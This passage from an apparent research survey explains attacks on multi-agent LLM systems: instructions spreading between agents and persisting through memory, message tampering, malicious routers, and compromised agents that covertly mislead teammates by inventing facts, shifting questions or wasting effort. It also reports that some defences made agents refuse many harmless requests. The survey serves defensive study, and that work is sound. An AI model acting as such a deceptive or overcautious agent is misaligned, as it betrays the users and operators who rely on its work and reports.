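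Planted instructions can also spread in reworded form, which makes them harder to search for than text copied word for word. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a simulated chemistry laboratory. In one run, a hijacked agent told another agent that a client urgently needed a certain mixture, which was explosive. That agent reported the new priority to the laboratory's manager agent. The manager then sent the robot engineer what looked like a routine request to prepare the equipment and follow the safety procedures confirmed with the hijacked agent.

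Information does not always spread between agents. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) got one agent in a group chat to reveal a secret, and the other two did not repeat it. This is weak evidence against spreading, because the agents ran on a small model (Llama 3 8B), the researchers ran each test only three to five times, and the other agents had no instruction to pass the secret on.

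### Persistence through memory

A planted instruction normally disappears with the context when a task ends. But some agents have a memory, which stores text and adds it to later contexts. If an agent saves the attacker's instruction there, the instruction can influence later tasks that have nothing to do with the hostile page.

Trail of Bits gave its web agent a tool for saving the user's preferences. The agent visited a page that presented the attacker's instruction as a preference for sending any code found on a page to the code agent without asking. The agent saved this instruction with the user's own preferences. When the user later asked about a page on birds that also contained code, the agent passed the code to the code agent, which ran it. The user's request had no visible connection to the first page.

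In another demonstration, the web agent passed code from a hostile page to the code agent, which ran it and created a second web page. The code agent then asked the web agent to visit the new page, where the web agent picked up the false preference.

Lee and Tiwari studied memory in a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents running on GPT-4o. The agents talked in random pairs, and one began with altered instructions. Before speaking, an agent recalled the three memories with the highest combined scores for recency, relevance and importance. A model rated importance from 1 to 10.

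To spread the instruction in this system, the attacker had to influence the importance scores as well as the conversations. GPT-4o gave the planted text an average importance of 1.94, which rose to 10.00 when the text also asked for the highest rating. With the higher rating, the instruction reached all the agents in about 5 turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50. At the lower rating, it died out after three turns because other memories displaced it.

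### What the defences cost in cooperation

An agent that distrusts other agents is harder to hijack but may also refuse legitimate requests. Peigné and colleagues measured both effects in five OpenAI models from 2024, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

The simulated laboratory had seven agents. After two ordinary messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of five agents, chosen at random. They excluded the manager, whose authority might have helped the attack, and the robot engineer, who might have carried out the order without spreading it. An attack succeeded if an agent told the laboratory robot to make the explosive mixture. The researchers tested each combination of model and defence 36 times.

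Two of the defences were safety instructions in every agent's system prompt. The passive version warned the agents about suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to stop malicious instructions from spreading. The other two, which the paper calls vaccines, were false memories of an earlier attack. The passive vaccine was a memory of refusing a malicious request, and the active one added a memory of warning the other agents.

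To measure cooperation, the researchers took agents with realistic message histories and gave them requests that were unusual but harmless.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

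The instructions prevented roughly half of the explosions but made the agents much less likely to help. The most extreme case was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, where active instructions prevented every explosion in 36 runs but reduced acceptance of harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had more explosions with either kind of instruction than with no defence, although this could be chance.

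Despite the paper's title, the vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation. The active vaccine also had the best average for safety, but its lead over the instructions is within the margin of error. It is less clear how well either result would hold in other settings. The attacks used only 12 malicious texts with one goal, and accepting odd requests is a rough measure of cooperation, since an agent could accept them all and still do its main job badly.

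### One agent or several, on newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on models from 2026. The closest test is by Malla and Siby, who used different attacks. They gave the same tasks, tools and model to either a single agent or a team of specialists, a comparison that Triedman and colleagues did not make.

In one attack, an email led to a fake Amazon login page, and the attack succeeded if the system entered the user's saved password. In the other, a shopping site returned an error, and the attacker's forum post offered a false fix that involved uploading the user's login tokens. The user had asked the system to look for fixes online and apply them, which helped the attacker. Each rate below comes from 36 runs, a third of them with extra safety instructions and a third with an added reasoning step.

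| Model | Fake login, one agent | Fake login, team | False fix, one agent | False fix, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% | 6% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% | 75% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% | 58% | 67% |

Single agents did better than teams in the two cases with the largest gaps. A single GPT-5.4 agent usually kept the password safe, and a single Sonnet 4.6 agent almost always rejected the false fix, but both did much worse as teams. The other differences are smaller, and GPT-5.2 did better as a team in both attacks.

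That advantage may have little to do with security. Of the GPT teams' 26 failures to carry out the false fix, 22 happened because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool, a mistake that would also have stopped a legitimate task.

Safety instructions also protected teams less reliably. In the false-fix attack, they reduced the success rate to zero for three of the four single agents but for only one of the four teams. Single agents with these instructions often avoided the attacker's post, while the teams kept opening it. Malla and Siby suggest that no agent in a team has enough of the context to recognise the attack early.

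## What can an attacker do by rewriting the messages between agents?

A planted instruction fails if any agent along the way drops it. Message tampering doesn't have this weakness, because the attacker changes a message after the sender has finished it. For example, the attacker could change the risk agent's score from 62 to 31 on its way to the orchestrator. A developer who inspected either agent would find nothing wrong.

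Hossain and colleagues observe that agents typically exchange messages without cryptographic authentication and often identify each other by role descriptions and the course of the conversation. An attacker who can read the channel can imitate both.

### The Agent-in-the-Middle attack

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, gave message tampering a formal definition and called their version Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM). A system consists of agents A_1 … A_n. Each agent A_i receives messages from a set of agents R_i and sends messages to a set S_i. In the chain

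A_1 → A_2 → A_3

the middle agent has R_2 = {A_1} and S_2 = {A_3}. The attacker picks one victim and intercepts only the messages on their way to it. They know what task the system is working on, but not its topology or its models, and they cannot touch any other channel, agent or tool.

The attacker runs an agent of their own outside the system. It reads the intercepted messages, judges how far its earlier text has moved the system towards the attacker's goal, and writes a new text for the victim. If I_t is the text it sends in exchange t, M_t the intercepted messages and G the goal, then

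I_t = A_adv(I_{t−1}, M_t, G)

The victim still writes its own messages to the other agents, so the attacker can influence those agents only through what it gets the victim to write. The victim's role also limits the attack. For example, an agent that only analyses user requirements cannot itself put malicious code into the finished product.

AiTM therefore depends more on persuasion than on editing. In the invoice system, an AiTM attacker would send the orchestrator a reason to approve the payment, then a better one if it still refused. Changing 62 to 31 is simpler, but He and colleagues did not test such edits.

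### Results in four topologies

He and colleagues built their test systems with two frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and used GPT-4o for every agent, including the attacker's, unless they were comparing models. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in biology and physics from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and programming problems from HumanEval and MBPP. They arranged the agents in four ways:

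- Chain: three agents, each of which sends its work to the next.
- Tree: four child agents discuss the task in pairs and report to two parents, who discuss it and answer.
- Complete: three agents all talk to each other, and a separate model draws the conclusion.
- Random: four agents get new connections for each task, and a separate model draws the conclusion.

The victim was the second agent, or one of the four children in the tree. For the multiple-choice questions, the attacker wanted the system to move the answer four letters along, so that A became E. For the programming problems, the attacker wanted the system to add a function that lists the files and folders in a user directory. In separate tests, the attacker wanted the system to refuse to answer. The table gives success rates for AutoGen.

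| Goal | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answer, biology | 93.1% | 40.7% | 43.9% | 51.5% |
| Altered answer, physics | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| Added function, HumanEval | 95.2% | 90.4% | 96.3% | 82.6% |
| Added function, MBPP | 96.9% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 76.8% |
| Refusal, biology | 96.3% | 93.7% | 94.9% | 89.2% |
| Refusal, HumanEval | 86.5% | 83.9% | 87.3% | 84.9% |

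The rates for Camel were also high, but the paper reverses its biology figures for the tree and complete topologies from one table to another.

The chain did worst on altered answers, probably because only its first agent received the question. The last agent had only the victim's message to work from. In the tree, the attacker lost control once the victim's pair had reported to its parent, and three other children had also worked on the question.

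The attacker succeeded more often when intercepting messages closer to the decision, where fewer agents are left to object. In attacks that altered biology answers in AutoGen, the success rate rose from 40.7% to 67.4% when the victim was a parent instead of a child. In the complete topology, it rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the victim was the third speaker instead of the second. In the invoice system, the channel into the orchestrator is similarly close to the decision.

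It is less clear that some topologies are safer in general. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) reran the attack with a newer open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B. With AutoGen, altered answers succeeded in 20.1% of cases in the chain and 83.7% in the complete topology, which reverses the original order. With Camel, the rates were 89.8% in the chain and 1.4% in the tree. Lun and colleagues wrote their own version of the attack, because the original code was not public, and used a wider set of questions. Their results therefore don't refute the earlier ones, but they give developers a reason not to rely on a particular topology for protection.

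### Why added code gets through more easily

He and colleagues suggest that the extra function succeeded more often because it leaves the requested program unchanged. A later agent can check that the program solves the problem and find no fault. An altered answer gives the other agents a reason to object, because it conflicts with what they can work out themselves. In the rerun by Lun and colleagues, every AutoGen topology produced the added code in 100% of cases.

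When the attacker's goal was to change the agents' answers, success depended a lot on how the attacker argued. He et al. wrote three versions of their attack text, each claiming more authority and giving better reasons than the last. In AutoGen's complete topology, the attack success rate on biology questions rose from 13.6% with the weakest version to 43.9% with the strongest. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used a stronger model, and less often when the agents did.

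Strict roles offered some protection. He and colleagues also attacked MetaGPT and ChatDev, two systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, where the agents work in a chain, the attack added the function in 75.7% to 100% of cases, whichever of four agents was the victim. In ChatDev, the attack never worked through the chief executive or the chief product officer, but it worked in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases through the chief technology officer and the programmer. ChatDev fixes the purpose and expected output of each phase, and of these four agents, only the last two take part in the coding phase.

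These experiments give little evidence about covert degradation, and none of the success rates measures how often an attacker could turn a right answer into a plausible wrong one. A user would notice a refusal immediately. An answer of E to a question with options A to D is also visibly wrong, and a reader could recover the right letter by counting back four places. The added function is closer to a covert attack, since a user might run the program without reading it. But He and colleagues counted a success whenever the function appeared in the output, even if the rest of the program did not work.

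### MAST: edits that stay close to the original

*Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhang et al., AAAI 2026) criticises AiTM because its persuasion is obvious and it needs a new template for each task. The paper's own attack, MAST, edits intercepted messages but keeps them similar to what the sender wrote. The attacker controls some of the channels, knows which agents the system has, and can watch the system over many rounds.

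MAST spreads its changes over several rounds, because a single small edit usually achieves little and a large one attracts attention. An attack model chooses a goal that suits the system's task. In each round, it then picks an agent and a small step towards the goal, or leaves the messages alone. Yan and colleagues trained this model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on simulated attacks. They searched over different steps, used GPT-4o to score the effects, and trained the model to choose the better steps more often. Depending on the benchmark, the attack's success rate was between 74.6% and 90.2% with this training and between 31.9% and 36.3% without it.

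Two limits keep the altered message m′ close to the original m. Both use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and wording. Cosine similarity compares two such lists and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The limits are

P(m′, m) ≥ 0.80

E(m′, m) > 0.92

where P is the average similarity between the subjects, predicates and objects of the two messages, and E is the similarity between the messages as a whole. MAST also imitates the sender's tone and keeps the format, such as code or plain text.

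A rewritten message can be false and still satisfy both limits. "The supplier's risk score is 62" and "The supplier's risk score is 31" differ only in the number, so the second would probably pass as an edit of the first. In the longer preprint, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case with a physics question. The attack changed quantitative relationships in the agents' reasoning during the first two rounds but not the third, and the agents still agreed on a wrong answer.

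### How well MAST hides

To measure stealth, Yan and colleagues had a separate model, the "tamper defender", check whether each message fit its sender, whether it was relevant to the task, and whether it contained anything malicious or odd. The agents and the defender both ran on Llama 3.1 70B. The table gives the lowest and highest results across six kinds of task in three topologies.

| Attack | Attacker's goal reached | Stealth score |
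|---|---|---|
| MAST | 71.8% to 95.3% | 67.5% to 82.6% |
| AiTM, chosen behaviour | 47.6% to 81.8% | 29.6% to 48.5% |
| AiTM, refusal | 62.2% to 84.6% | 12.1% to 31.9% |
| AutoInject, which sends an agent a message with an error | 16.6% to 36.5% | 61.7% to 76.9% |

MAST is the only attack in the table that does well in both columns. The similarity limits have little effect on its success. When Yan and colleagues removed the limit on P, the stealth score fell by 19.6 to 25.0 points, while success changed by less than 5 points in either direction.

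The comparison of success rates is less fair. MAST chooses its own goal for each task, and Yan and colleagues count an attack as successful when that goal shows up in the final output. AiTM had to reach a fixed goal, and its figures average the three levels of persuasion, including the weak ones. The goals MAST chooses may also be easy to reach or do little damage. Yan and colleagues define the attacker's aim as lowering the quality of the system's work, but they don't report how much it fell.

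The stealth score is also hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues don't specify whether it is a share of messages or of whole runs, and they give no score for unaltered conversations, so we don't know how often the defender raises false alarms. If it is a share of messages, it overstates how often an attack that takes several rounds stays hidden. For example, if each altered message independently has a 75% chance of escaping detection, the chance that three all do is 0.75³, or about 42%. An attacker also needs to reach the goal and stay hidden in the same run, but the paper reports the two separately.

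Yan and colleagues tested MAST with stronger models. With GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the defender, the attack's stealth fell only slightly on some tasks. With GPT-4o as the agents, its success rate on MMLU questions in the chain fell from 81.6% to 63.7%. They call the drops from stronger agents marginal, but a drop of 17.9 percentage points is not. Both models are old by now, and nobody seems to have tested MAST against the strongest models of 2026.

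### Who can get onto the channel?

All of these results assume that the attacker already has access to the message channel. He and colleagues refer to known eavesdropping techniques, particularly against decentralised systems, but did not demonstrate one. Lun and colleagues simulated the interception inside a single program. The success rates therefore measure what an attacker could do with access to a channel, not how hard it is to get that access.

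In many systems, it would be very hard for an attacker to control only the message channel. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that AutoGen and MetaGPT run mainly in native code, where agents communicate through function calls or between processes. If all the agents run in one process, there is no network traffic between them to intercept. Someone who can change their messages must already control the program or the computer it runs on, and could just as well rewrite a system prompt, forge a tool output or change the final decision. For this attacker, the only real advantage of tampering with messages is that the agents' prompts still look right when somebody checks them.

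Agents run by different organisations have to communicate over a network, usually protected by TLS, the encryption that web browsers use. TLS stops an outsider who only has access to the network, unless they can break the encryption, forge a certificate or find some other way around it. But it protects a connection only as far as its endpoint. If a message passes through a third party's gateway or message broker, the connection ends there. The gateway decrypts the message, determines where to send it, and encrypts it again for the next connection. Lun and colleagues point out that the gateway's operator can read and change the text in between without breaking any encryption. Anyone who has broken into the gateway can do the same.

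| Arrangement | Who could change a message | What else they could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| All agents in one process | Someone who controls the program or computer | Change prompts, tools and the decision |
| Different organisations, direct TLS connection | Someone who defeats TLS or controls an endpoint | Depends on how they got in |
| Different organisations, third-party gateway | The gateway's operator or an intruder there | Read and change everything that passes through |

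The attacker in the last row has more power than He and colleagues assumed. The operator of a gateway that carries all of a system's messages can see the system's topology and change the message that matters most, instead of trying to persuade one victim. The measured rates may well be too low for this attacker, but they mostly don't apply to an outsider facing a direct TLS connection.

### The router between an agent and its model

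Even agents in a single process usually reach their models over a network. Developers often put a router, also called a relay, on this path to forward requests to several model providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the reasons for using one: managing access keys, switching between models, saving money and having a fallback when one provider fails.

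A router sits between an agent and its model, not between two agents, but an attacker who controls it can achieve the same effect as rewriting messages between agents. The risk agent's model writes the message to the orchestrator, and the router handles that text before the risk agent does. If the router changes the score from 62 to 31, the risk agent itself sends the wrong score. If the orchestrator uses the same router, the attacker can also change the orchestrator's decision directly.

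Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, looked at 25 widely used applications where a custom connection would make sense, and found that 23 let users supply their own credentials or endpoint. Those 23 applications permit a router, but the count doesn't show how many people use one. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 428 routers and found nine that injected code into responses and 17 that accessed credentials the researchers had planted. According to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, one of the nine was among 28 paid routers and eight were among 400 free ones. None of the four agent frameworks in the study checked whether a response had changed on the way.

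Luo and colleagues also measured a covert attack from this position, which neither AiTM nor MAST quite provides. Their test router changed the part of a model's response that the agent acts on, then had the same model rework the surrounding text to match. On real bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites, the altered code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of cases while the public tests still passed. On APPS, a large set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. The developer would see working code and a report of success. These experiments used coding agents rather than teams of agents, but the attack would work on a team for the same reason, which is that the public tests checked whether the code worked and did not check what the attacker had changed.

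### What a signature would change

A digital signature lets the receiver check that a message is exactly what the sender signed. The sender needs a secret key, and the receiver needs a reliable way to know which key belongs to the sender. If the risk agent's program signed the score of 62, a gateway could still read and forward the message, but the orchestrator's program could detect if the gateway changed the score to 31. The program has to check the signature itself, because a model can't verify a message by reading the words "signature valid", which the gateway could have written.

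A signature also has to be added before the message reaches the router. One that the risk agent's program adds would not reveal a dishonest router, because the score would already be wrong when the program signed it. Luo and colleagues therefore want the model provider to sign the parts of a response that an agent acts on. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) addresses the same problem with a system that runs the router in protected hardware that can prove which program it is running.

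According to Lun and colleagues, agents rarely sign their messages because the secret keys are hard to manage. Someone has to issue, store and replace them, which is a burden when several organisations run the agents, and agent frameworks tend to leak what is in their context. Key management should be easier within one company, but the channel is also less exposed there.

Signatures protect a message only after the sender has written it. If an attacker rewrote the risk agent's instructions, the agent itself would report a score of 31, and its signature would be valid.

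## What can one agent with altered instructions do?

A signature is no help if the attacker has rewritten the risk agent's own system prompt. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, write the system prompts of a system with one compromised agent as

p_1, …, p_j + δ_j, …, p_n

where each p is an agent's honest system prompt and δ_j is the text that the attacker adds to agent j's prompt.

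The added text is in the agent's context at every step, where the model's instructions normally appear. A compromised agent can keep arguing for the attacker when another agent objects, whereas a hijacked agent may return to its original instructions. If the orchestrator asks why a supplier with three disputes scores only 31, the risk agent can answer that the disputes were small and old. It also keeps its name, tools and credentials, and the other agents normally get their risk information from it.

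Altering an agent's instructions requires more access than planting text on a web page. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, suggest that a company selling a multi-agent system could include an agent designed to use up tokens, the units of text that customers pay for. They also consider an agent that turns malicious during a run because of outside data or tools. In either case, users can see the agents' conversation and the final result but not the system prompts.

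### Early experiments with faulty agents

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first papers to compare altering an agent with altering its messages. One method, AutoTransform, uses a language model to rewrite an agent's profile. The model identifies the agent's task, lists mistakes that other agents would probably miss, and adds them to the profile without removing the agent's normal functions. The other method, AutoInject, leaves the profile unchanged and puts errors into the agent's messages, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences of every message.

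With GPT-3.5, the two methods did similar damage. AutoTransform lowered the systems' performance by an average of 11.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and AutoInject by 12.1. With GPT-4o, AutoTransform lowered it by 18.2 points and AutoInject by 11.3. Huang and colleagues explain that the altered GPT-3.5 agents gradually lost track of their instructions to make mistakes and began to follow other agents' requests for corrections. GPT-4o, the stronger model, followed its altered instructions better, which made the compromised agent more harmful.

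Huang and colleagues also compared three structures, with two systems in each. Systems whose agents work in a chain lost 23.7 points on average, those whose agents all talk as equals lost 10.5, and those with an agent above the others lost 5.5. The researchers think the higher agent limits the loss because it sees several answers to the same problem and can compare them.

The structure may not explain the whole gap. In the chains, the faulty agent wrote the code, while in one hierarchical system it was one of two debaters under a judge. Both hierarchical systems also did all four kinds of task, but one chain and one system of equals did only programming. Performance fell most on programming, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for maths, 5.4 for judging texts and 4.7 for translation.

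The errors AutoInject introduced sometimes helped, improving one debate system's results at judging texts by up to 12.1%. Huang and colleagues also tried two defences. One tells every agent to challenge the messages it receives, and the other adds an agent to review and correct messages. Together, the defences recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems where they were tried.

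### Nonsense and plausible bad work

A compromised agent can return false results, arbitrary results or none. *TAMAS* calls such an agent Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way. The attack succeeds if the system gives a misleading output or fails its task.

The benchmark covers education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with a team of four specialists in each field. Kavathekar and colleagues wrote ten cases per field for each attack. They tested ten models in AutoGen and some of those in CrewAI as well. The table gives the results for the Byzantine agent in AutoGen.

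| Who acts next | Average of ten models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator decides | 43.6% | 20% (GPT-4o-mini) | 60% (Qwen3 32B) |
| Fixed order | 47.4% | 26% (GPT-4o-mini) | 66% (Qwen3 32B) |
| The current agent decides | 47.4% | 28% (GPT-4o) | 70% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

Instructions planted in tool outputs succeeded in 27.4% of cases with an orchestrator and 56.4% in the fixed order. These figures measure how often an agent called the attacker's tool, so they don't show whether altering a prompt works better than planting an instruction.

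Some of the Byzantine agent's successes may be tasks that would have failed without the attack, since a failed task counts as a success for the attacker. On harmless tasks in the fixed order, GPT-4o agents called only 49% of the tools they needed. GPT-4o judged the outcomes, and its labels for this attack scored 80% against human labels.

Kavathekar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that talks nonsense is also easy to notice. They tested a subtler agent that did nothing harmful itself and only tried to persuade the others. It failed with every model, domain and arrangement. They suggest that current agents may resist attacks that rely on persuasion alone.

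This is hard to reconcile with the Agent-in-the-Middle attack, which often succeeded by persuasion, unless persuasion works better for some goals than for others. It is probably harder to talk another agent into a malicious action than into a wrong answer, because a wrong answer looks like ordinary work.

### Four ways to do a job badly

The compromised agents in *Who's the Mole?* stay polite, fluent and in role. Xie and colleagues define four kinds of behaviour:

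- Settling on a poor solution ("suboptimal fixation"): The best result is O*, but the agent keeps arguing for O′, which is worse but defensible. It appeals to safety or simplicity and plays down the alternatives. In one example, a team adds so much error handling that its code works but is hard to maintain.
- Changing the question ("reframing misalignment"): The agent gradually moves the team from the user's question Q to a related question Q′. A risk agent could turn a discussion of whether a supplier is risky into one about whether it delivers on time.
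- Presenting an invention as agreed fact ("fake injection"): The agent cites a standard, custom or expert consensus that does not exist. In one example, it recommends a software library that nobody ever wrote. The team adopts it and the program fails.
- Wasting effort ("execution delay"): The agent raises minor concerns and asks for more checks. The result stays about as good, so O ≈ O*, but the cost rises from C to a much larger C′.

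Xie and colleagues tested these behaviours in three structures. In the centralised one, a coordinator assigns subtasks to solvers and collects their answers, and a validator does a final check. In the decentralised one, the agents discuss the task as equals and vote. In the layered one, an analyst at the top splits up the task, solvers work on the parts, and a validator at the bottom combines and checks their answers.

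All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. The tasks came from six collections: multiple-choice questions (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro), school maths (GSM8K), arithmetic, biographies and programming (HumanEval). Each team answered 100 questions per collection, with one compromised agent in a random position. The table gives the average accuracy across the collections, weighted equally.

| Behaviour of one agent | Centralised | Decentralised | Layered |
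|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70.7% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| Settles on a poor solution | 61.7% | 67.2% | 67.2% |
| Changes the question | 63.5% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| Presents an invention as fact | 61.3% | 57.0% | 63.7% |
| Wastes effort | 71.0% | 74.5% | 74.7% |

The decentralised team was especially vulnerable to invented facts, which reduced its accuracy from 84% to 55% in programming and from 70% to 45% on biographies. Changing the question cut its programming accuracy to 51%. Arguing for a poor solution worked better on multiple-choice questions, where another option usually sounds reasonable. It reduced the layered team's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 66% to 50%.

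In tests by Xie and colleagues, when the compromised agent changed the question, the layered team's accuracy on school maths fell from 94% to 69%, while the decentralised team's fell only from 96% to 89%. These results don't support the paper's description of the layered structure as robust, or its claim that the layered team's accuracy on school maths stayed high under every attack. On average, the centralised team lost the least accuracy to changed questions and invented facts, but it was also the least accurate to begin with.

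Wasting effort hardly affected accuracy, but it increased token use by 25% in the centralised team, 49% in the layered team and 56% in the decentralised team. None of the other behaviours increased token use by more than 12%. The decentralised team already used the most tokens, so the attack added about 3,600 tokens per task there, compared with about 550 in the layered team.

Larger teams did not reduce the compromised agent's influence. In decentralised teams where one agent changed the question, programming accuracy fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six. It also fell as discussion rounds increased from one to four. Xie and colleagues don't describe teams of the same sizes without a compromised agent, so some of the decline could come from the difficulty of coordinating more agents.

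### Looking for the compromised agent

Xie and colleagues propose a detector, AgentXposed, based on HEXACO, a psychological model of personality with six traits, one of which is honesty-humility. The detector has access to what the agents write and to public information about their roles, but not to their system prompts.

A language model first scores each agent from 1 to 10 on every trait, based on its role and early messages. It updates the scores as the agents work. For one agent and one trait, the deviation after turn t is

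Δ_t = |s_t − s_0|

where s_0 is the initial score and s_t is the current one. If the average deviation exceeds 1, the detector starts to question the agents. The questions depend on what each agent has already said and borrow from the Reid technique, a method of criminal interrogation. The answers change the scores again, and the detector identifies the malicious agent by the size of its deviation.

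Xie and colleagues tested the detector on conversations about MMLU questions. The ranges in the table cover the three structures.

| Behaviour | Share of compromised agents found | Share of flagged agents that were compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Settles on a poor solution | 73.8% to 77.5% | 81.1% to 83.8% |
| Changes the question | 66.3% to 70.0% | 77.5% to 78.9% |
| Presents an invention as fact | 66.3% to 67.5% | 76.8% to 79.4% |
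| Wastes effort | 56.3% to 63.8% | 75.0% to 78.5% |

The detector did better on two cruder attacks, in which the agent stated false facts outright or had a manipulative and callous personality. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures in the table, was above 89 for both attacks in the centralised team. For the four hidden behaviours, it ranged from 64.8 to 80.5. HEXACO also gave better results than two other personality models, the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types.

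Between a sixth and a quarter of the flagged agents were honest, even though every conversation apparently had a compromised agent. In a company where almost every agent is honest, most of the flags could be false. The deviation measure may also miss an agent that has worked for the attacker since its first message, because the initial score it is compared with already reflects its bad behaviour.

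Xie and colleagues tried two ways of dealing with an agent once it was found to be arguing for poor solutions. Removing it raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings, but lowered programming accuracy in all three structures, perhaps because the team had one fewer member. Keeping the agent and having a simulated client remind it of its role and the task raised programming accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

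A compromised agent's persistence can also reveal it. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes small classifiers that score each message on six qualities, such as accuracy, logic and relevance. The classifiers use a model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of a text influences the next word. When agents were altered with AutoTransform, the classifiers caught 77.5% to 88.3% of the malicious messages.

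The system also removes any agent that has had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. In the tests, this caught every compromised agent and no honest ones. But the rule is suited to catching agents that make mistakes all the time. A risk agent that misreports only one supplier would stay far below the 80% threshold.

### An attacker who knows only one agent

An attacker may be able to make an agent argue for a wrong answer without changing its system prompt. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, assume an attacker who can run one agent's model and inspect its internals, but knows nothing about the other agents. The attacker adds a suffix to the text the group has to judge. The suffix needn't make sense to a human reader.

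A suffix that fools one agent may stop working as soon as another agent disagrees. The attack, M-Spoiler, therefore prepares for disagreement by simulating a debate. The known model debates a stubborn copy of itself, which objects whenever the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Another copy picks the most stubborn of several objections. The attacker's program then adjusts the suffix so that the known model is more likely to give the wanted answer in every round. For a debate of two rounds, it minimises

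L = (L_1 + 0.6 L_2) ÷ 1.6

where L_k is the negative logarithm of the probability that the known model gives the wanted answer in round k. The first round has more weight because it tends to set the course of the debate.

In the main test, the agents had to decide whether each of 48 requests was harmful or safe. All were harmful, and the attacker wanted the group to call them safe. The known agent ran on Qwen2 7B. In groups of two, where both agents had to agree, the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time when the other agent ran on Llama 3, 57.6% with Llama 2, 20.1% with Mistral and 7.6% with Vicuna. Making the suffix without the simulated debate lowered the success rate to 72.9% with Llama 3 and 25.7% with Llama 2, but the choice of the other model had a larger effect.

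Liu and colleagues then added more Llama 3 agents and let the majority decide:

| Agents in the group | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 (both must agree) | 96.5% |
| 3 | 64.6% |
| 6 | 35.4% |
| 11 | 22.2% |
| 101 | 9.4% |

The decline comes from adding agents that don't run on the known model. In another test, where a third of the agents always ran on the known model (this time Llama 2), the success rate rose from 57.5% with 3 agents to 72.5% with 15. A company that runs many agents on one model therefore gets less protection from a vote than it might expect from the number of agents.

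These results also help explain why larger teams did worse in Xie and colleagues' experiments. A programming team produces one piece of work together, so a changed question can affect everything that follows. When agents only choose between two labels, each additional honest agent can help outvote the attacked one.

The attacked agents' arguments were often poor. Liu and colleagues showed ten people 48 of the agents' responses, and people almost never agreed when an agent claimed that a harmful request was safe. When the task was to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, people agreed with the agents' wrong answers nearly 30% of the time.

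These experiments used only openly available models from 2024 or earlier. Most were small, but the attack also succeeded 89.6% of the time on Llama 3 70B. A filter that rejects improbable text worked well against suffixes that looked like gibberish, but it was largely ineffective when the attacker used a method that produces more natural text.

### What each study counts as success

The success rates and losses in these studies describe different things, and some of the measures cannot register slight harm in a single case.

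| Study | What the researchers measured | Could it register slight harm in one case? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Loss of performance compared with an honest team | Yes for translation, no for the other tasks |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | Whether the output was misleading or the task failed | No |
| Xie and colleagues | Loss of accuracy and extra tokens compared with an honest team | Yes for cost, no for accuracy |
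| Liu and colleagues | Whether the group gave the attacker's answer | No |

Translation is the exception because Huang and colleagues used a graded score, which can fall slightly when a translation gets slightly worse, whereas a program either passes its tests or fails them.

Accuracy can therefore understate the harm done by the agent that settles on poor solutions. This agent tries to make the team choose a worse solution that still works, such as code with too much error handling. If that code passes the tests, it counts as correct, and the attack seems to have done nothing. When this agent reduced the decentralised team's programming accuracy from 84% to 74%, the drop reflected only programs that failed, not any that passed but had become slower or harder to maintain.

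Measuring only decisions has a similar problem. Suppose the compromised risk agent takes 5 points off every supplier's score. With a limit of 40, this changes the decision only for suppliers whose honest score is between 40 and 44. A test on a hundred ordinary suppliers might show few or no wrong payments, even though an attacker with an honest score of 43 would get paid. To see the effect on the other suppliers, the company would have to compare the compromised agent's scores with those of an honest agent.

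## Why can one small change alter the final decision?

The orchestrator in the invoice example relies on one score, so whoever controls that score controls the payment. The company could instead ask five agents to assess each supplier and go with the majority. How much this helps depends on how many agents the attacker can influence and whether the agents' mistakes are independent.

### One bad vote out of five

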